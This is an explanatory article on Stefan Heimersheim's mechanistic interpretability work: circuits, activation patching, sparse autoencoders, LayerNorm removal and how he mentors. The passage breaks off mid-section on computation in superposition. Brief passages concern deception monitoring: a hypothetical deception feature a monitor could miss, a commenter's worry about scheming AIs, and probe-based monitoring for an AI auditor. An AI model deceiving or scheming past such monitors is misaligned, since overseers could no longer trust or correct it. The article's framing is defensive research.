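# Stefan Heimersheim's mentoring and teaching in mechanistic interpretability

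## Heimersheim's path from trainee to mentor

Stefan Heimersheim is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of trained neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. He came to the field from astronomy, after a PhD at the University of Cambridge on Bayesian inference and 21 cm cosmology, which studies the early universe through a faint radio signal from hydrogen. He entered interpretability through SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, and then worked at two AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. He left FAR.AI in February 2026, according to its author page, *Stefan Heimersheim*, and is now a member of technical staff at Google DeepMind.

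At Apollo he worked on basic methods for breaking neural networks into parts and on using interpretability to detect deception in language models. He co-organised the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. He has also written teaching material for beginners and supervised early-career researchers, including at least ten in three short programmes in 2024 and 2025.

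### The parts of a language model

A single sentence can illustrate most of the terms that he and his mentees use. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, as the possible next token. One prompt in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) is "The house at the end of the street was very", and the small open model Qwen2-0.5B gives "quiet" the highest logit.

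The model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. In Qwen2-0.5B, a list of 896 activations, called the residual stream, passes through 24 layers at each token position. Every layer reads from this list and adds something to it, and Heimersheim tells beginners to think of it as a kind of "shared memory". At the position of "very", the list initially holds little more than the identity of that word, but after the last layer it holds the information used to rank "quiet" first.

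Each layer has attention heads (14 in this model) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information between positions, so one might carry the fact that the sentence is about a house forward to "very". The MLP works on each position separately and computes new information from what is already there. At the token "Paris", it might add that Paris is the capital of France. Heimersheim calls the idea that MLPs store facts this way "folk wisdom", and the facts have proved hard to locate in particular parts of the model.

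A feature is a concept that the model is thought to represent, usually as a direction in the space of those 896 numbers. If so, the activation for "the soft green sofa" (a pattern from one of Heimersheim's lists of project ideas) is roughly the sum of a direction for softness, one for green and one for sofas. But a space of 896 dimensions has only 896 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that the model uses a much larger number of almost perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other slightly. This works only while few features are active at once, as in the sofa phrase, where the directions for volcanoes and tax law stay at zero.

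Researchers try to recover these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Given the activation for the sofa phrase, an ideal SAE would pick out three directions from thousands. Heimersheim sees plenty of evidence that current SAEs do not yet find the right directions.

### The docstring circuit

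As a trainee in the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, Heimersheim worked with Jett Janiak to find a circuit, a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable task. Neel Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, supervised them. Their write-up, *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, is about a toy model that Nanda had released, with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They picked the task by scanning code for places where this model did much better than a similar three-layer model.

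A docstring is the description a programmer writes inside a function. One common style lists the function's arguments in order, each on a line beginning with ":param". If the arguments are load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already covered load and size, the word after the next ":param" should be files. The toy model gets this right about 75% of the time.

The model could produce that answer by looking up which name follows size in the function's definition, by counting lines and taking the third name, or by ruling out the names already used. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that it did at least the first two, and they wanted to study only the first. So they added extra names to the definition to make counting and elimination give wrong answers. The model chose correctly 56% of the time on this harder version, compared with 17% for guessing.

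To see which heads mattered they used activation patching, which means replacing activations in one run of a model with those from another run. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one in which, for instance, a random word stood in for files in the definition. Then they overwrote the normal run's activations with the corrupted ones, one place at a time. Wherever this damaged the prediction, the model had been relying on the information at that place. The route they traced goes like this:

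1. Within the definition, one head in the second layer and one in the third pass the identity of size along, by way of the comma after it, to the position of files.
2. Within the docstring, a head in the second layer finds size on the most recent finished line and copies it to the final ":param".
3. Two heads in the last layer use the match between these two copies to locate files in the definition, and copy it out as the answer.

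Steps 1 and 2 use the same second-layer head, which behaves differently depending on the surrounding text. The pair had not seen this before in this kind of work.

To test how much of the behaviour this explains, they kept eight heads and patched all the others with corrupted activations, and the model scored 42%. Adding a ninth head raised the score to 48%, and two more raised it to 58%, slightly above the intact model. Removing two particular heads from the intact model raised its score to 72%. So some heads hurt performance on the task, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding heads and call the result the circuit. In later notes, written mostly for mentees, Heimersheim warns against taking early circuit papers, including the docstring one, as having found the real mechanism; they show a way in which a transformer could do the task. He considers circuit analysis unpromising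 for now because circuits "are not crisp", which he takes as a sign that researchers are dividing models into the wrong units.

He also worked with Arthur Conmy and others on finding circuits automatically, in a NeurIPS 2023 paper listed on his ML Anthology page, *Heimersheim, Stefan*.

### His role in MATS

Heimersheim was a trainee at MATS, but there is little evidence that he mentored there. His 2024 post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* presents Apollo work that grew out of his own research at MATS. MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page of mentor profiles, listed Nanda, Conmy and Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research among the mentors in September 2025, but not Heimersheim. Sharkey told applicants that other Apollo staff might help supervise, depending on the project. Heimersheim may therefore have helped a MATS scholar informally, but Sharkey's comment doesn't show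 that he did, and the page doesn't establish who mentored in other cohorts.

### Supervising in short programmes

His documented mentoring took place in other, similar programmes. An applicant fills in a form, usually does a test task and an interview, and joins a mentor for a few months of research that should end in a paper or post. An important difference between programmes is who chooses the project, and when.

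Participants at LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) chose projects after they were admitted. The 2024 round ran full-time from 1 July to 20 September in a shared London office. According to LASR Labs, participants would spend the first week learning about and criticising around twelve proposed projects, to develop a sense of which research is worth doing. They would then state their preferences, and the organisers would sort them into teams of four, which would have the remaining eleven weeks to write and submit a paper.

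Heimersheim, then at Apollo, supervised one of these teams, which built on work he had already begun. On 5 July, at the end of that first week, he published *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), part interim report and part proposal, and announced that he would pursue the proposal with a LASR Labs team over the next three months. The team was Janiak, Chatrik Singh Mangat, Giorgi Giglemiani and Nora Petrova. They produced two papers, both about how altering a model's activations changes its output. Janiak led the first, which Jacek Karwowski of the University of Oxford also co-authored. The second was *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024). LASR Labs later told applicants that workshops had accepted all five papers from the round.

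Janiak was an unusual mentee because he and Heimersheim had been trainees on the same project two years earlier, and he had kept publishing since, including a follow-up on the docstring model's two-purpose head. He already had a research record in the field when he joined LASR Labs, so the paper he led is weak evidence of how well Heimersheim mentors beginners.

Heimersheim did some of his supervision outside any named programme. Daniel Lee ran the experiments for *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) and wrote them up "with advice from Stefan". Lee also thanks the four members of the LASR Labs team for discussions.

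In 2025 Heimersheim supervised two projects with mentees from both MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students), which the Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs, and SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research). One continued work he had started at MATS. LayerNorm, a step in many transformers that rescales activations before each attention or MLP block, complicates interpretability because it makes the effect of any one component depend on all the others. In 2024 Heimersheim had removed it from the smallest GPT-2 model with some extra training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), the mentees extended this to the whole GPT-2 family. Schaeffer and Subkhankulov, from MARS, wrote the training code and scaled up the removal, while Baroni and Khara, from SPAR, tested what the altered models were useful for. Heimersheim coordinated the project and advised throughout.

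Removing LayerNorm raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) only slightly, by about 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models. The benefit to interpretability was mixed. Direct logit attribution is a shortcut for estimating how much a component contributes directly to the output. Its estimates for attention heads were off by an average of about 49% of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small, but were exact once LayerNorm was removed. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, did not improve, although LayerNorm had been a leading suspected cause of its errors. The paper became a poster at ICLR 2026 under a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

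Heimersheim took a larger share of the work in the other project, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). The primary contributors were two mentees, Sara Molas-Medina and one whom the team's June 2025 post credits as Jai. Heimersheim supplied ideas, ran the final experiments and helped with the writing. The team examined a small network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons by spreading each function over many of them, which is called computation in superposition. They traced its apparent advantage to an accident in the set-up that had mixed up the training labels.

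The June post still lists Apollo as his employer. By that November, when the Pivotal Research Fellowship was recruiting for early 2026, he was at FAR.AI. Pivotal is a nine-week programme in London. Unlike LASR Labs, it has people apply to particular mentors from the start, so their choice of mentor largely determines the kind of project they do. Pivotal Research's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists him as a mentor in mechanistic interpretability for the seventh cohort. According to Harvard FAS Career Services, that cohort ran from 9 February to 10 April 2026, so it began in the month he left FAR.AI.

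Pivotal described its selection in more detail for the next round, which ran from 29 June to 28 August 2026. Applicants completed a general form and a separate section for each mentor. Shortlisted applicants then had a short video interview, a mentor-specific work task and a personal interview. Pivotal puts its usual acceptance rate at around 3%. Fellows have weekly one-to-one meetings with their mentor and with a research manager, who helps with project scope, obstacles and career plans. Strong projects can continue for up to six months afterwards with funding and further mentorship.

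## The tutorial, the patching guide and the notes for beginners

Heimersheim was still a trainee when he wrote *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2023), a tutorial for people newer to the field than he was. It came out of the same SERI MATS cohort as the docstring circuit, and its full title adds "in 50 lines of code or less". He tells readers that a weekend is enough to start practical research. They need basic Python, a working idea of what a transformer does, and a free Google Colab account to run the code. The code uses TransformerLens, Nanda's library for reading and overwriting a model's activations.

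### Finding Alex Hart's surname

The example prompt is "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which should continue with "Hart". The code uses a slightly longer version, "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex". With a start marker at position 0, the first "Alex" is at position 4, "Hart" at 5 and the second "Alex" at 11. GPT-2 Small ranks only a few verbs above "Hart" as the next word, and it ranks "Hart" well above any other name.

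Heimersheim first works out that the model has to register that "Alex" occurred earlier and then copy whatever followed it. To find where the model represents the surname, he runs it on the same sentence with "Carroll" in place of "Hart" and saves the activations. Then he runs the original sentence and overwrites the residual stream at position 5, about halfway through the network, with the saved version. "Carroll" rises to near the top of the predictions and "Hart" falls to rank 1,920. The two sentences differ only in the surname, so the activations at that point must carry it.

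In his everyday work he automates this with a loop that patches each of the 12 positions at 13 depths, for 156 runs. It scores each run by the logit difference, here the logit for Hart minus the logit for Carroll. The plot shows that the surname stays at position 5 for most of the network and moves to position 11 mostly around layer 10.

Changing the first "Alex" to "Sarah" shows how information about the first name moves between positions. It starts at position 4 and moves to position 5 around layer 4, so the activations at "Hart" then also hold the first name. It reaches the final position around layers 5 and 6, and after layer 7, patching any earlier position has no effect. The patches that do have an effect leave the model unable to work out the surname, so the logit difference drops towards zero, but they don't make the model prefer Carroll.

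GPT-2 Small spreads the work over many layers. Heimersheim guesses that this is typical of a model much larger than the task needs, so he switches to a two-layer model, where the steps are clearly separate. The first layer moves the first name to position 5, and the second moves both names to position 11.

He then patches one attention head at a time. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 1.6 is in the second layer. It has by far the largest effect, and heads 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1 have smaller ones. Patching each head at single positions shows where it acts:

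| Head | Where it writes | Proposed role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Position 5 ("Hart") | Records that "Alex" came just before |
| 0.1 | Position 11 (second "Alex") | Records where "Alex" appeared earlier |
| 1.6 | Position 11 | Copies "Hart" to the end as the prediction |
| 1.1 | Position 11 | Contributes to the surname; role unknown |

One layer could not do this task, because an earlier step must first link "Alex" to "Hart". With two layers, head 0.2 can copy information about "Alex" to the position of "Hart". Head 1.6 then matches the final "Alex" to that information and copies "Hart". This is an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. The model could also match positions instead of words. Head 0.1 would then record that the earlier "Alex" was at position 4, head 0.2 would record at "Hart" that the preceding position was 4, and head 1.6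 would match the two.

The last step is to look at the attention patterns, which show how strongly each head draws on each earlier position. Heads 0.1 and 0.2 look as expected, and head 1.6 attends to the surname. Heimersheim was "pretty certain" that the simple induction circuit was present. He thought the position-matching version was probably there too, but he had not run the patching experiment that would confirm it. He also could not tell what head 1.1 was doing.

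His confidence in the simple circuit seems about right for this sentence, because patching intervenes on the model and measures the result, which is stronger evidence than an attention pattern that happens to fit. But the tutorial covers only one sentence and a few name swaps. He calls comparing only Hart with Carroll "somewhat unprincipled" and says researchers would usually test all the symmetrical combinations.

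### Why the direction of patching matters

The tutorial always copies activations from the altered sentence into the original. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and explain why copying in the other direction, or denoising, can give a different result. Noising finds activations that are necessary for the model's answer, because replacing them breaks it, while denoising finds activations that are sufficient to restore it.

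Suppose that component C produces the output and reads from two earlier components, A and B. What happens when a researcher patches only A depends on how C combines them:

| | Noising A | Denoising A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C needs A AND B | Breaks the answer | No effect, because B is still corrupted |
| C needs A OR B | No effect, because B still works | Restores the answer |

So noising finds all the parts of an AND in one pass, and denoising finds all the parts of an OR. (In their paragraph on the OR case, Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" where they mean noising.)

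Both structures occur in real transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND. Backup heads, which start doing a job only when the usual head fails, behave like an OR. They hide part of the usual head's importance, though rarely all of it. In a 2023 study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The same may happen on a small scale in the tutorial's two-layer model. If the model uses both versions of the induction circuit, noising head 0.1 leaves intact the version that works without it, and the experiment understates what 0.1 contributes.

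Denoising can also mislead, as they illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the results of every earlier step. A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies a slice through the circuit and may miss important components upstream.

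They recommend checking a proposed circuit by noising everything outside it on a wide range of prompts and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Janiak had applied this test to the docstring model. If the behaviour survives, the chosen components are enough for those prompts, but a smaller set might also be enough, and other prompts might need different components.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters for the same reason. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can patch from "The Louvre is in" and find the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation finds the components that track the language. Neither experiment will find a component that does the same thing on the original and corrupted prompts, such as one that encodes that the answer should be a place.

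Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested metrics and corruption methods on models with up to 6 billion parameters, but they only patched clean activations into corrupted runs, which left the question of direction open. The 2024 guide addresses it with toy circuits and practical experience, but has no systematic comparison on real models. That hardly matters for the AND and OR cases, since the results follow from the definitions, but the toy examples can't show how often real circuits resemble either one.

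### How a metric can mislead

After each patch, a researcher has to measure how much the output changed. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because each component adds to the residual stream and so contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logits. The model computes probabilities by exponentiating the logits, so the same contribution can change them by very different amounts. If there are only two candidate answers, each at 50%, a component that adds 2 to the correct logit raises the correct answer's probability by 38 percentage points. If the correct answer is already 4 logits ahead, the same contribution adds less than 2 points.

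Metrics based on rank or accuracy are worse for exploring because they change only when the answer crosses a threshold. In an example with GPT-2 Medium and the Eiffel Tower, the rank of the correct answer jumps at about layer 15, while its probability jumps at about layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Someone using only one metric could easily misidentify the decisive layer.

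The logit difference can produce false positives too. A corrupted model usually puts a lot of weight on the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model will reduce that weight, so the difference will improve as if the patch had restored the right answer. Checking the two logits separately helps catch this. More generally, it helps to compute several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. No metric fully solves the problem of heads that hurt performance, which Heimersheim had encountered in the docstring circuit. Leaving these heads out can make half a circuit look complete.

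### The notes for mentees

By the time he wrote *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, Heimersheim had become doubtful about the kind of analysis the tutorial and guide teach. He wrote these notes quickly and describes them as folk wisdom and recent results. They cite Anthropic's October 2024 work on crosscoders (a relative of SAEs that can span several layers), and he wrote them before he left Apollo in the second half of 2025.

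Much of their content is a rough working picture in which each layer does something like one step of serial computation. Early layers turn isolated tokens into representations that reflect their context, and later ones seem to build new features from old ones with AND and OR operations. They also include more specific observations, such as that GPT-2 Small appears to use about four dimensions to represent a token's position, three of which trace out a helix. An SAE trained on these activations splits the helix into segments and represents each one as a separate feature. He tells readers to watch for such "buckets" as a sign that the model builds the representation from simpler parts.

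A reader asked who "we" referred to in the notes. Heimersheim answered that most researchers in the field probably more or less agreed, but that his selection was "very biased towards 'people I talk to'". Another reader pointed out that Heimersheim had mixed up two terms, and he removed them.

He warns about early circuit papers because a set of heads that patching shows to be sufficient on the chosen prompts may still be only a small part of what the model does. Because circuits have no clear boundaries, he considers finding better units than heads and layers the main problem in the field.

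The evidence also fits Nanda's 2025 view that models have some understandable high-level structure plus a very long tail of minor heuristics. If he is right, researchers would keep finding small contributions whatever units they chose. Nobody can rule this out until someone finds units that give crisp circuits.

SAEs were supposed to supply those units. Heimersheim doubts that current SAEs find the right directions, and points out in the notes that a single SAE feature tends to affect more features in the next layer than a person can follow. Circuits built from SAE features therefore also lack clear boundaries.

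He also tested one of the arguments in favour of SAEs, and posted the results in *StefanHex's Shortform*, his page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. SAEs reconstruct activations well, and he had initially taken this as solid evidence that activations are sums of a few features. But SAEs could also do well if activations simply fall into clusters. So he sorted the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, into thousands of clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This crude method accounted for 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones.

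His first version put the figure as high as 90% and made SAEs look much worse. Other researchers had trouble reproducing it, and it turned out he had scored the clusters and the SAEs with different definitions of explained variance. He corrected the post and now treats the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. The result does weaken the original argument, because good reconstruction alone is little evidence that the features are real. He remains "somewhat SAE-sceptic" for other reasons, such as how strangely SAEs behave when he feeds them their own reconstructions.

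### Are neurons enough?

One response to the trouble with SAEs is to go back to individual neurons. In 2026 Heimersheim commented on Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. A neuron that seemed to respond to two unrelated things, such as cars and dogs, might respond to one, such as a V shape. Heimersheim calls this an important contribution, but he does not believe the stronger claim that neurons are all that researchers need. He also worries that people vastly overestimate the state of the field.

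His main objection is that language models seem to carry out more separate computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. In another post he gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" to get "basketball". GPT-2 stores more facts of this kind than it has MLP neurons, so it can't use one neuron per fact. He expects that it uses something like computation in superposition.

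He also has doubts about the evidence. Researchers often interpret a neuron from the inputs that activate it most strongly, which may give a plausible but incomplete interpretation. Some of the essay's experiments reduce a layer to 10 neurons and show no superposition. But superposition works only with large numbers of neurons, so he would not have expected to see it.

Heimersheim also expects to disagree with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do, and introduced a method for tracing circuits from neurons. This is a real result, but matching SAEs won't persuade someone who already thinks SAEs find the wrong features. The objection from numbers is stronger, although it depends on counting a model's independent computations, which nobody can yet do directly.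 Heimersheim said he might change his mind in either direction once Cammarata's technical paper came out.

### Writing up results

Heimersheim also advises mentees to build a paper around the plot or result that is easiest to explain. During his PhD he wanted to fit all his data and every nuance into his figures, and he has seen several mentees do the same. He thinks the first figure should let readers see at a glance whether the rest of the paper is worth reading. The detail can go in appendices, and interesting complications can have their own sections.

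One objection is that this encourages cherry-picking. He answers that the results should be strong enough to hold up under almost any presentation, and that simplicity makes cherry-picking harder. When he sees a convoluted metric, he wonders whether the authors chose it because the obvious one didn't work. This is a good answer for metrics, but it helps less when someone reports a simple metric only for the model or dataset where it looks best. Readers need the detail in the appendices to check for that. Simple axes can also hide mistakes, as "variance explained" did in his own clustering post.

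### Who uses the materials

The patching guide has readers among people who already work on or study interpretability. A graduate reading group at UC Berkeley scheduled it for 20 February 2026, alongside the paper that introduced ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in GPT models. The pairing makes sense because the guide discusses the weaknesses of the noise-based patching used in that paper. The guide has also influenced *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. The library cites the guide and offers both noising and denoising, with the preferred answer as the clean run and the rejected answer as the corrupted run.

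There is less evidence of people working through the tutorial, though at least a few did. One early reader of *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, who was preparing for SERI MATS, called it "immensely helpful". Another commented on Heimersheim's post that they had rewritten the notebook to stop it from running out of memory on Colab. Heimersheim also offered a one-hour talk based on the tutorial, with the same prerequisites.

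### Comparison with Nanda's guides

In *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, an early guide for newcomers, Nanda apologised for linking so often to his own work, explaining that few people were making teaching material for the field. He advised readers to spend at least a third of their time writing code. His longer guide from September 2025 emphasises practice even more, advising newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and only then build up to full research projects.

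Heimersheim's tutorial fits easily into that first month. Like Nanda, he has people intervene on a real model before they have read much. They differ mostly in scope. Heimersheim works closely through a single technique, while Nanda covers the whole research process, from choosing a problem and testing hypotheses to finding a mentor and using language models as tutors. They nearly agree on writing. Nanda wants a paper reduced to one to three claims, because readers won't remember more than a few sentences.

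They differ more on which techniques to trust. Nanda lists four as essential, including activation patching, using SAEs, and looking at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Heimersheim has doubts about the last two. Nanda also has reservations about SAEs, and calls the run of papers making small improvements to them a fad. But he still recommends SAEs as tools, particularly when a researcher doesn't know what to look for.

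Teaching material like this may have helped the field grow. Lawrence Chan, then a researcher at ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in 2023 that introductory material and concrete project ideas were a key reason for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability. He noted that other areas, such as research on deceptive AI, had no comparable lists of projects. He credits Nanda, Callum McDougall "and others". Chan doesn't name Heimersheim, who may be among the others, though his own project lists came later.

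Chan offers this as an opinion, without data on why people joined. Other attractions for beginners could explain some of the field's growth. Nanda points out that experiments need little computing power and give quick results. The tutorial, for example, runs on a free account.

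## How he sets projects and chooses mentees

Heimersheim publishes many of his project ideas, so newcomers can see what he would like people to work on before they contact him. Three of his LessWrong posts list short, medium-sized and larger projects. In each post, he asks interested readers to get in touch and links to a "mentoring doc" that describes some of the projects in more detail.

### The project lists

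The short projects are mostly quick checks of things researchers tend to assume. One tests whether activation steering is just fancy prompting. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. In the best-known example, Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Heimersheim suggests that newcomers start with an experiment that needs no access to activations. After every chat message, they insert a reminder that the model is obsessed with the bridge. If this produces much the same behaviour, steering does little that a prompt can't. He expects a difference, because he thinks models can ignore instructions more easily than changes to their activations.

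Two of the three medium-sized projects concern LayerNorm and computation in superposition. The third is to look for circuits by clustering the units of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP with a larger, sparser layer. The larger projects include activation plateaus, sensitive directions and an attempt to make a whole small model sparse, so that each feature interacts with only a few others. Heimersheim warns that the obvious way to do this, penalising every interaction during training, takes a lot of compute. He considers finding an efficient way the main question.

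He had also contributed to an earlier list at Apollo Research. *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (Sharkey, 2024) presents ideas that the interpretability team generated while deciding what to do next. Apollo hoped to help people enter the field, as Nanda's list of 200 open problems had done, but that list was by then over a year and a half old. The team labelled each idea with the name of whoever suggested it, and warned that not everyone endorsed every idea as a high priority.

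Three of the ideas have Heimersheim's name on them. One is to show that SAE features belong to the model and not only to the dataset. Another is to find out whether the specialised features in large SAEs are real or composites of simpler ones. He worries, for example, that an SAE might learn a feature for "deception in exams", and that its general deception feature would then stop responding to cheating in exams.

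His third idea is to understand a very small language model from the first layer to the last, perhaps one trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Elsewhere he explains that he isn't that hopeful about such models, because they may produce sensible sentences using little more than statistics about which two or three words tend to occur together. If so, even a full explanation would teach researchers little. Someone choosing this project should first check whether their model works this way.

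### Whom he takes on

For Pivotal's summer 2026 fellowship, Heimersheim offered to mentor two projects on "fundamental or pragmatic interpretability". He expected most mentees to know transformers and to have spent more than 40 hours on related projects. But Heimersheim, who had come from astronomy himself, encouraged researchers and engineers from other fields, such as neuroscience postdocs, to apply even without much interpretability experience.

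In the August 2025 call for his MATS stream, Nanda welcomed applicants of all backgrounds and levels of experience. In one earlier cohort, five of his eight mentees had started with minimal experience of the field. Applicants had to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and send him a write-up. His ideal application would teach him something new. About 32 people would go on to a paid five-week online phase, and about eight of them would then do 12 weeks of research in person.

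The two approaches are closer than they look, because Nanda let people study for as long as they liked before starting the task, and a beginner who did well might easily have put in 40 hours too. The main difference is that Nanda judges a piece of work from every applicant, then sees 32 people do research before he commits to eight. Heimersheim has two projects and nine weeks, which leaves little time for teaching the basics. His guideline saves unsuitable applicants some effort, but hours are a crude measure of ability, so it may put off a fast learner who would have done well on Nanda's task.

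### Fundamental or pragmatic work

Most of Heimersheim's listed projects are fundamental, meaning that they study how models represent and compute things in general. He wants researchers to find a model's "true features", the units it actually computes with. To show why this matters for safety, he imagines researchers who train an SAE on a model playing the board game Risk and find what looks like a feature for strategic deception. The model may instead be using a broader feature for power dynamics, which happened to coincide with deception in those games. Anyone monitoring the supposed deception feature would then miss other deception that comes from the same source. He thinks that reliably listing all the true features active at a given moment would be close enough to mind-reading to give substantial confidence in a model's alignment.

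Someone asked him how a method that works on GPT-2 through GPT-5 could be trusted on the next model, which might use concepts that no human has. He answered that some methods, including SAEs and his own perturbation experiments, don't take human concepts as input. They rely on mathematical regularities in the model, and he sees no reason for those to disappear when the concepts become alien. Methods that rely on human concepts, as many supervised ones do, would probably fail on such a model.

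This is a good reason to expect a working method to last, but it doesn't show that anyone will find one. SAEs are his example of such a method, and he doubts that they find the right features. Nanda has become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models and prefers "model biology", the study of their high-level properties, and applied interpretability, in which researchers try to do something useful and check rigorously that it works. He still supervises basic science, but sets a higher bar for it.

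The best argument for Nanda's approach is that it gives clearer feedback. A researcher can compare a deception detector with simpler methods and find that it adds nothing, but researchers have not agreed on a test for whether a feature is true. Applied work can also succeed even if complete understanding is impossible.

Research that needs decades may come too late if powerful AI is a few years away. Heimersheim replies that AI able to automate AI research would also speed up interpretability, and could do decades of work in months or years. One commenter objected that these AIs might quickly reinvent whatever people had done beforehand, or might be scheming by the time they became useful. The commenter was tempted to give research that depends fully on this speed-up about a third of the priority it would deserve if powerful AI were more than ten years away.

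Heimersheim also supervises applied work. He argues that developers should use probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, at two stages of monitoring. The first probe would screen everything using little compute, and the second would help an AI auditor examine whatever the first flagged. His mentee Avi Parrack led a paper on probes that assist an auditor.

### Removing LayerNorm from larger models

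Two of the medium-sized ideas closely match later mentee papers, although the sources don't show that the mentees took them from the list. The LayerNorm entry builds on Heimersheim's work with GPT-2 Small, in which he gradually removed LayerNorm during fine-tuning (further training) with little loss of performance. He wanted to know what the model had used LayerNorm for, whether the method would scale to something like the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and whether existing SAEs would still work afterwards. He was also unsure whether the method needed about as much computing as training GPT-2 Small from scratch, which takes perhaps 10 GPU-hours.

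*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removes LayerNorm from models as large as GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. LayerNorm divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation, which varies from position to position. His mentees replaced this number with a fixed average, which makes the step linear. Replacing it everywhere at once ruins the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained briefly after each change. An early version worked on GPT-2 Small but not on larger models, and they had to add a penalty that kept the standard deviations similar across positions.

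The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, the dataset they used for fine-tuning:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | Cost of removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

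All four altered models have lower loss than the originals here, but only because they had extra training on this kind of text. The fair comparison is with models that had the same training and kept LayerNorm.

On the Pile, a more varied dataset, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.4 before removal to 130 after it. The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so a very small number of sequences caused almost all of the increase, apparently because the model made extremely confident wrong predictions on them. When the team filtered out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters, the increase for XL fell to 0.025. The small increase reported as the headline result therefore holds for ordinary text, but anyone using this model on unusual input should be careful.

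All the models with LayerNorm removed were overconfident, which partly shows what LayerNorm does. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP that affect all the logits about equally and rely on LayerNorm to change how confident the model's predictions are. Disabling any one of the top three in GPT-2 Medium raised the original model's loss but had no effect once LayerNorm was removed. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap in loss, so LayerNorm seems to make a small, lasting contribution. The team left tests on newer models, such as Gemma, for future work.

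### A toy model of computation in superposition

The other medium-sized idea was to train a small network that computes in superposition. Hänni and colleagues had already designed one by hand in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair of its input features to within a small error. Heimersheim wanted to know whether training would lead to the same algorithm. He also wanted a test case for methods that split networks into parts. He warned readers to pick a task that a network can't solve without doing the computation.

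In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues published a model that seemed to fit. It takes 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time, and has to apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, to each. It has only 50 neurons, each of which can do this perfectly for one input. Ignoring an active input adds 1/6 to the loss on average, so a network that handled half the inputs and ignored the rest would have a loss of 1/12 (about 0.083) per active input. The trained network did better, with a loss of about 0.06.

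*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, by Jai Bhagat, Molas-Medina and others, explains where that advantage came from. Braun's network stored its inputs as random, almost perpendicular directions in a larger space, and a residual connection carried them straight to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons had to correct this as well as compute ReLU, so their target for output *i* was really

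ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where the matrix M describes the leakage.

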